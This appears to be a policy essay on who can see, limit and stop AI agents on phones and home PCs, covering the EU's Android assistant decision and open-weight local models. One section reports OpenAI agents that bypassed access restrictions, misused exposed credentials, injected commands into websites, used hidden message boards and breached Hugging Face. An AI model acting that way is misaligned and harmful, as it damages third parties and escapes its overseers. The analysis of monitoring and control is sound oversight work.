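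About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. On these devices, Gemini can respond to a spoken command at any time and act inside other apps, while assistants that the owner installs mostly can't. Bruegel (2026), an economic think tank, argues that competitors need access to the phone itself because people generally carry only one. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, welcomed the decision because it thought Android users would otherwise be locked into Gemini as their only system-level assistant.

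The decision covers 11 features. For five of them, Google may require an assistant to pass a certification process first.

| Purpose | Google may require certification | No certification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | None | Home button; spoken wake words |
| Understanding the situation | Data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on context | Live input from the microphone, camera and screen |
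| Taking action | Tasks that apps offer; screen automation; phone settings | None |
| Using the phone's resources | None | Built-in AI models; the assistant's own models; running in the background |

Screen automation is the feature most like Doubao's. An assistant could open the owner's shopping list and a supermarket's app in a separate virtual window, then tap through the order while the owner does something else. The owner would then be less likely to notice a mistake as it happens. Android already has such a system, called Computer Control, but only Google's services can use it.

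European app makers may have less say over AI agents than Tencent does in China. According to the European Commission, an assistant can use a named task such as "send a message" only if both the app and the phone's owner have made it available. For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the owner's consent. An app maker that objected might still be able to use its servers to log the owner out, as happened to Doubao's users.

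Google has to provide most of the features by August 1, 2027, free of charge and on other manufacturers' Android phones too. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

### Google's objections

Google's main security objection concerns the right-hand column. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, write that any app could ask, without vetting, for continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen, which is what spyware makers want. The European Commission answers that competitors will have to meet the same conditions for consent and awareness as Google. Such access therefore need not be hidden, but Google is still right about a strange gap in vetting, because an assistant may need a certificate to change the screen's brightness but not to watch the screen all day.

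Kleidermacher and Liderman, who run Android's security work, also object to the requirement that owners be able to bypass certification and give any app a feature such as screen automation. They call such loopholes a gift to scammers. Google has a good point, since somebody who can be talked into installing an app can also be talked into letting it operate the phone. But Google's own advanced flow is also a bypass, and Google relies on a restart and a day's wait to make it safe enough. The same delay might work for bypassing certification. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept the delay, because the decision forbids unnecessarily cumbersome settings and extra friction.

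The two sides also disagree about the outside firms that will certify assistants alongside Google. Kleidermacher and Liderman say that an app could get access through one of these firms without any oversight by Google. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, describes considerable oversight. Google approves the certifiers and can revoke certifications. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant based on "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users immediate harm. Google does seem to lose the right to review each application itself.

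In *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, Google says phone makers already play a key role in vetting assistants, and it would prefer to keep relying on them. ZTE's partnership with ByteDance on the Doubao phone is an example of this arrangement, although Google had no part in it. ZTE gave ByteDance's agent power over other companies' apps, and nine months passed before the makers of those apps got a formal way to refuse. ZTE may have examined the assistant carefully, but a commercial partnership gives outsiders no way to tell.

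### The opposite complaint

Wolters Kluwer argues that the Commission left Google with too much control. The five features that may require certification are nearly the same as those that competitors need most. Google will also write the detailed conditions, and some of the Commission's own conditions are hard to measure, such as that an assistant may have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". In its 2025 decision on how Apple's iPhones work with other companies' devices, the Commission had insisted that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from access.

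This change of mind may be sensible, because a misbehaving headset can do much less damage than an agent with access to every app. But the conditions could also exclude agents that would be easier for their owners to oversee. One condition refers to "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let an assistant act on the user's intent by itself. Depending on how Google interprets this, a deliberately simple agent with a small model and a few narrow tools might not qualify.

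Outsiders will also find it harder to check Google's conduct than they would have under the April draft, which required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. The final decision requires a public version of only the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others.

*The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from the free-market network EPICENTER, had proposed in April that every assistant get ordinary app-level access and that deep access depend on certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The final decision also has two levels of access, but Google writes the conditions for the deeper one. EPICENTER's version would make it harder for Google to shape those conditions around Gemini, though Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that security standards for agents are still at an early stage.

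Google must publish draft terms by February 1, 2027 and start accepting applications on May 1. These terms will probably matter more to competitors than the list of features.

### Apple proposes a go-between

The decision applies only to Google, but Apple treated the April draft as a threat. In its reply to the consultation, Apple (2026) objected that the draft left consent screens as the only protection. It argued that people can't follow how lasting permissions for several apps interact, and that only the operating system could set limits across the whole phone.

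Apple proposed putting a trusted agent in the operating system between an assistant and the owner's data. Suppose the owner asks a competitor's assistant to send Ana a flight number. The assistant would pass the request to the system's agent, which would check it against what the owner had asked for, find the number and send it. The assistant would never get direct access to the owner's mail.

The idea resembles the brokers and checkpoints described earlier, but it has two weaknesses. Apple would handle its competitors' requests while offering an assistant of its own. Apple also calls the go-between "AI-native", which may mean that it relies on a language model. If so, hidden text in an email might fool it too. Anderson wanted a checkpoint small enough for people to verify, and a large model would not meet that requirement.

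In June 2026, Apple said it would not bring its new Siri AI to iPhones and iPads in the EU with iOS 27, though Macs there would get it. Apple gave no release date, according to *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026). Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* said regulators had accepted none of its proposals for supporting other assistants safely, but this is Apple's side of the negotiations. As a result of the delay, neither Siri AI nor a competitor got the disputed deep access to iPhones in the EU.

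Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026) describes a scenario in which Google could remove Gemini's special powers in the EU and make it an ordinary app. Every assistant would then be equal because none would have deep access to the phone. That would leave fewer agents to worry about, but European owners would lose features available elsewhere.

### More agents and more choice of who watches

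Android phones as a whole are easier to secure if few companies get deep access, since each additional assistant needs checking and gives attackers another target. But an owner who installs one assistant is exposed to that assistant's faults, not to those of every other assistant on the approved list. For that owner, the extra danger from allowing more assistants is mostly that a scammer could persuade them to choose a bad one. Relying on a single assistant is also risky, because a serious flaw in Gemini could affect a large share of Europe's phones at once.

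Competition could also improve oversight. When Google supplies both the agent and the system that limits it, Google is checking its own product. With a competitor's agent, Google has a reason to notice misconduct and restrict it, much as Apple did after the complaints about Muse, but it also has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Phone owners can benefit from Google's scrutiny without Google abusing it only if the rules are specific enough for outsiders to see when Google applies them unfairly.

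| | Who lets the agent in | Who else can block it | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao phone | ZTE and ByteDance | Makers of individual apps | Use the assistant only in apps whose makers have not refused |
| Developer verification | Google, after checking the developer's identity | Google, by cancelling a registration | Use the advanced flow |
| EU decision, from 2027 | Google or an approved certifier, for five features | Google, by suspending an assistant | Choose an assistant, or bypass certification |

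The European arrangement gives owners the most choice and keeps someone responsible for checking powerful agents. It would be safer if certification also covered the microphone, camera and screen, and if the bypass had a waiting period like the one in the advanced flow. Neither change would stop competitors from offering an assistant as capable as Gemini.

### Who could see, limit and stop an agent inside an Android phone

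On the Doubao phone, the owner could check an order before paying and stop giving the assistant tasks. App makers could limit the assistant by refusing it permission or logging its users out. On other Android phones, the owner could remove an agent installed as an app or withdraw its permissions. European owners are due to get more say from 2027 over which assistant can use each feature, but Google will be able to suspend a certified assistant.

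ByteDance and ZTE could change the assistant's powers through an update, and ByteDance could stop honouring a refusal without asking the owner. Google could cancel a developer's registration or slow down the advanced flow. It could also tighten its certification terms, but it must publish them, so competitors would probably notice the change before most owners did.

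## Open-weight agents that no provider can see

Tencent can log an agent out of WeChat, and Google will be able to suspend a certified assistant, without touching anybody's phone. This supports the objection that people can oversee an agent from outside the device, whoever controls the device's lower layers. The objection is strongest when a company runs the model and keeps records of its work. But anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so an agent can use one on its owner's hardware with no such company involved.

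### What OpenAI found in its own records

By October 2, 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters story that Geo News published as *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* (2026). The agents had bypassed access restrictions, used exposed credentials, injected commands into websites and turned public pages into message boards. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) adds that a notice does not prove a hack, because OpenAI also sends notices when it can't tell whether information was meant to be public.

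These agents' activity arose during training and evaluation, not on customers' laptops, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI ran the models and held the records, so it was far better placed to notice it than a provider that sees only what a customer's device sends.

OpenAI was still slow to act. An internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call traced the alert to agents using such a board to move through the network, but decided that the evaluation could continue. In July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and suspected an AI agent, but did not learn until the following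 week that OpenAI was responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Others waited longer, including Australia's government, which said that OpenAI told it on September 10 about a June intrusion into a site holding Medicare data. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) also describes further cases found by Transluce, a non-profit research lab outside OpenAI. Transluce reported strong evidence of such activity as early as March and some evidence of it in mid-September, after OpenAI had announced stricter controls.

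One of the message boards was on a German programming wiki. When its moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, an agent posted a workaround on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers who studied the wiki inferred that OpenAI employees had noticed the agents and shut them down (described in Fortune, 2026). If they were right, OpenAI could stop the agents when the moderators could only delete their pages.

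The records also made a late investigation possible. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of them. AI picks out possible cases, and people examine the evidence. TechSpot puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day. Provider-side detection was therefore of some use even here, but it depends on staff responding to warnings and on the company telling the people affected.

Monitoring by providers also reduces ordinary customers' privacy, because a provider has to examine harmless users' conversations to find dangerous users. According to Gizmodo, when OpenAI's systems detect a user planning to harm others, they flag the conversation for human review, and the reviewer can report an imminent threat to the police.

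### What can run on a computer at home

The best open-weight models are close to the best commercial ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the leading open model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, and the gap was 93 days. It had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete and finds a gap of about 4.4 months.

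Neither figure describes a typical home computer. A model's parameters have to fit in memory, or the machine has to keep fetching them from a slower disk. Owners often compress each parameter to four bits, or half a byte, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes (GB), plus some working space. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Parameters | Memory at four bits each |
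|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 13 GB |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 GB |
| Edge0-145B | 145 billion | 73 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB |

Muse Glimmer and Inkling 2 Mini can run on gaming hardware. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and Open Magazine's *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop* (2026) reports that it runs on consumer graphics cards. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Mini generates about 200 tokens (word fragments) a second on two RTX 3090s, which are older gaming cards.

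Larger models need newer or more expensive machines. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) describes desktops and laptops designed for local AI, the best of which have 128 GB of memory. Edge0 (2026) says its 145-billion-parameter model runs on a compatible laptop with peak memory of 29 GB. That is 1.6 bits per parameter, so the software must either compress the model heavily or keep part of it out of memory. The leading American open model, Ergo, wouldn't fit on a 128 GB machine even at two bits per parameter.

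Small models can run agents, but not always well. In the first independent test of Inkling 2 Mini on real coding work, the model read the code but never edited a file. Alex Ellis, who runs a small software company, found that a local version of the Chinese model Qwen earned back the price of its graphics card within two or three months. But in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) wouldn't trust it unsupervised, because it got stuck in loops and made things up, especially when compressed to fit a consumer card.

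Agents that no provider can see may also need closer watching than hosted ones. Running them costs little beyond electricity, so owners may be tempted to leave one working all night. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found its own agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time and a task that might be impossible. Nobody has shown that small local models react in the same way, but an owner would be wise to set a time limit.

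### What is missing without a provider

Suppose an owner runs OpenClaw with Muse Glimmer on a desktop PC and asks it to email last quarter's revenue. The model reads the sales report on that PC and writes the email there. Meta trained the model but receives neither the request nor the report, while the mail provider receives the finished email.

If the owner instead asks for a thousand fraudulent emails, Meta still receives nothing, so it can't raise an alert, refuse the request or close an account. It could take the model off its website, but existing copies would keep working. The model itself may refuse, but owners can retrain an open model to refuse less. ThreatDown, a security company's publication, describes "guardrail-free" models that anyone can download.

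Investigators would also have less evidence after an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies three kinds of information that help explain what an agent did: its activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and details of its tools. A provider may hold much of this for a hosted agent. The agent on the desktop PC has logs only if the owner's software keeps them, and the owner can delete them. A careful owner benefits from having the whole record without having to share it, but a fraud victim may be left without evidence.

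### NVIDIA's limit on mining

Hardware might be able to restrict open-weight agents where a provider can't. NVIDIA, which makes most of the graphics cards used for AI, has already tried to restrict what owners of its gaming cards could compute.

In February 2021 NVIDIA announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and perform them at about half speed. Miners had been buying cards meant for gamers. NVIDIA offered miners a separate line of processors, and in May it extended the limit to new versions of several other gaming cards. It did not slow down cards that people already owned.

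Gamers saw little benefit. Cards stayed scarce and expensive throughout 2021, and prices fell in 2022 as mining became less profitable. NVIDIA lifted the mining limit by mistake for some owners in March 2021. Miners later recovered much of the lost speed, and by May 2022 they could recover all of it. Criminals who stole NVIDIA's internal data early that year demanded that the company remove the limit. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and a driver released the next month reportedly removed the limit.

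Restricting AI models would be harder than restricting Ethereum mining, which was a single published procedure with a recognisable pattern. Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, but so do photo editors, a lot of scientific software and the game features that sharpen the picture. A chip that slowed this multiplication would slow all of them.

A more precise method would identify the model itself. The chip could compute a hash of the parameters, much as a PC measures its boot loader, and refuse any model on a list. But the list would miss copies with even slight changes. The chip could instead run only models with an approved signature. That would also block models the owner had trained or adjusted at home, and it would give whoever approved the signatures control over AI on every such computer.

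Halving the speed also hinders an agent less than a miner. A miner at half speed may lose money on electricity and give up, but an agent still sends its fraudulent emails, just a few hours later.

### Chip rules and consumer hardware

Most proposals for governing AI through chips concern data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends leaving small-scale computing out of such rules. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide, whereas ordinary people own computers for many private purposes. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, examined a stronger measure for export-controlled chips, called offline licensing. Under this scheme, a chip needs a signed licence that covers a set amount of computing and must be renewed.

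Those controls do reach a few gaming cards. Under the American rules of October 2023, a chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres escape the controls on advanced AI chips if they score below 4,800. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 performs about 660 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives

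660 × 8 = 5,280,

so the controls cover it. They restrict where companies may send the card, but not what its owner may run.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. Its purpose was to catch smuggling, but as introduced it could also cover a card like the RTX 4090. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply models and on organisations that use AI systems, but its definition of a "deployer" leaves out people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Mozilla writes that Washington debated a ban on the models themselves in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. None of these measures would stop an owner from running a downloaded model on a card they already have.

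NVIDIA opposes going further. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a hidden way to disable a chip is a vulnerability that hackers and hostile states would eventually find, and that it would endanger hospitals and other services that rely on the chip. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government built-in access. Researchers found flaws in it. Reber accepted tools such as remote wiping on a phone because the owner chooses to use them.

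NVIDIA had a commercial interest in saying this, since Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold in China. It also sells hardware for local agents and now releases models to run on that hardware. *What Nvidia's local Bolt AI models mean for your work* (Owen, 2026) describes two models meant to run agents on PCs without sending the work to the cloud.

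The security argument is still strong against a secret switch but weaker against a publicly known restriction, such as the mining limiter that NVIDIA announced before the cards went on sale. But even with a public licensing system, someone who stole its key could disable millions of machines. The system would also have to keep owners from bypassing it, which Seth Schoen's owner override was meant to avoid.

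### When the owner is the danger, and when the restriction is

The case for restricting local models rests on people like the owner who sends fraudulent emails. Control of the device gives that owner more power over the agent and everyone else less. Improvements to permissions, containers or capabilities wouldn't help the victims, because the owner can switch all these protections off. As models improve, one such person will be able to do more harm, and an open model that proves dangerous can't be recalled.

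The Hugging Face incident also supports the case for open-weight models. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack, commercial models refused to process the data because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* explains that this also avoided sharing the attacker's data and any stolen credentials with another company. According to Platformer, NVIDIA then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, partly out of frustration at those refusals.

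A chip that ran only approved models could have left Hugging Face with the same problem and no alternative. It might also have stopped a criminal from running a model without guardrails, but criminals can rent servers, buy older cards or look for a way around the limit, as miners did. Honest owners are more likely to accept the restriction, so for consumer hardware I expect it would currently do more harm than good.

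That judgment depends on what small models can do. If a model that fits on a gaming graphics card could help someone cause mass casualties, even an unreliable barrier might be worth having. The barrier would be better placed before release, when the developer can test the model and decide not to publish it, because nobody can reach all the copies afterward.

### What a bank or a mail provider can do

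An agent that nobody can see still needs other people's services to do most things that matter outside the computer. It can't move money without a bank or send ordinary email without a mail server. The operators of these services can see what the agent sends them, whichever model produced it.

A mail provider can limit how many messages an account sends in an hour, which would slow down the fraudulent emails. It can also keep deleted messages for a month, which helps an owner whose own agent goes wrong. A bank can cap daily transfers, delay the first payment to a new recipient, or ask for confirmation on a second device. If the agent controls only the PC, it can't approve a confirmation request on the owner's phone.

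These rules apply equally to a person, a hosted agent and a local one, so the bank doesn't need to know which it is dealing with. That makes them less intrusive than Play Integrity, which can block a customer for running an unusual version of Android. They also don't depend on any layer of the PC, and for these actions the objection to the precondition argument succeeds.

It succeeds only for these actions, though. A bank can't see an agent deleting family photographs from a disk or reading a partner's messages. The bank may also fail to recognise a bad payment if it is small and goes to a plausible recipient, since the agent uses the owner's account. And not every service has a bank's resources. The volunteers who ran the German wiki had to remove the agents' pages by hand, and if the agents had run locally, no provider like OpenAI could have switched them off.

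### Who could see, limit and stop an open-weight agent

The owner could see whatever the agent's software recorded, limit the agent with a sandbox or narrower credentials, and stop it by ending its processes or turning off the computer. The model's developer could do none of these things. Banks, mail providers and websites could see and limit what the agent did through them, and could close the owner's accounts.

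The maker of the operating system could still use an update to change what the owner saw, and NVIDIA could use a new driver to change how the card behaved. Someone who tampered with the model or the program that runs it could also change what the owner saw. The owner would then have no provider's records to compare with their own.
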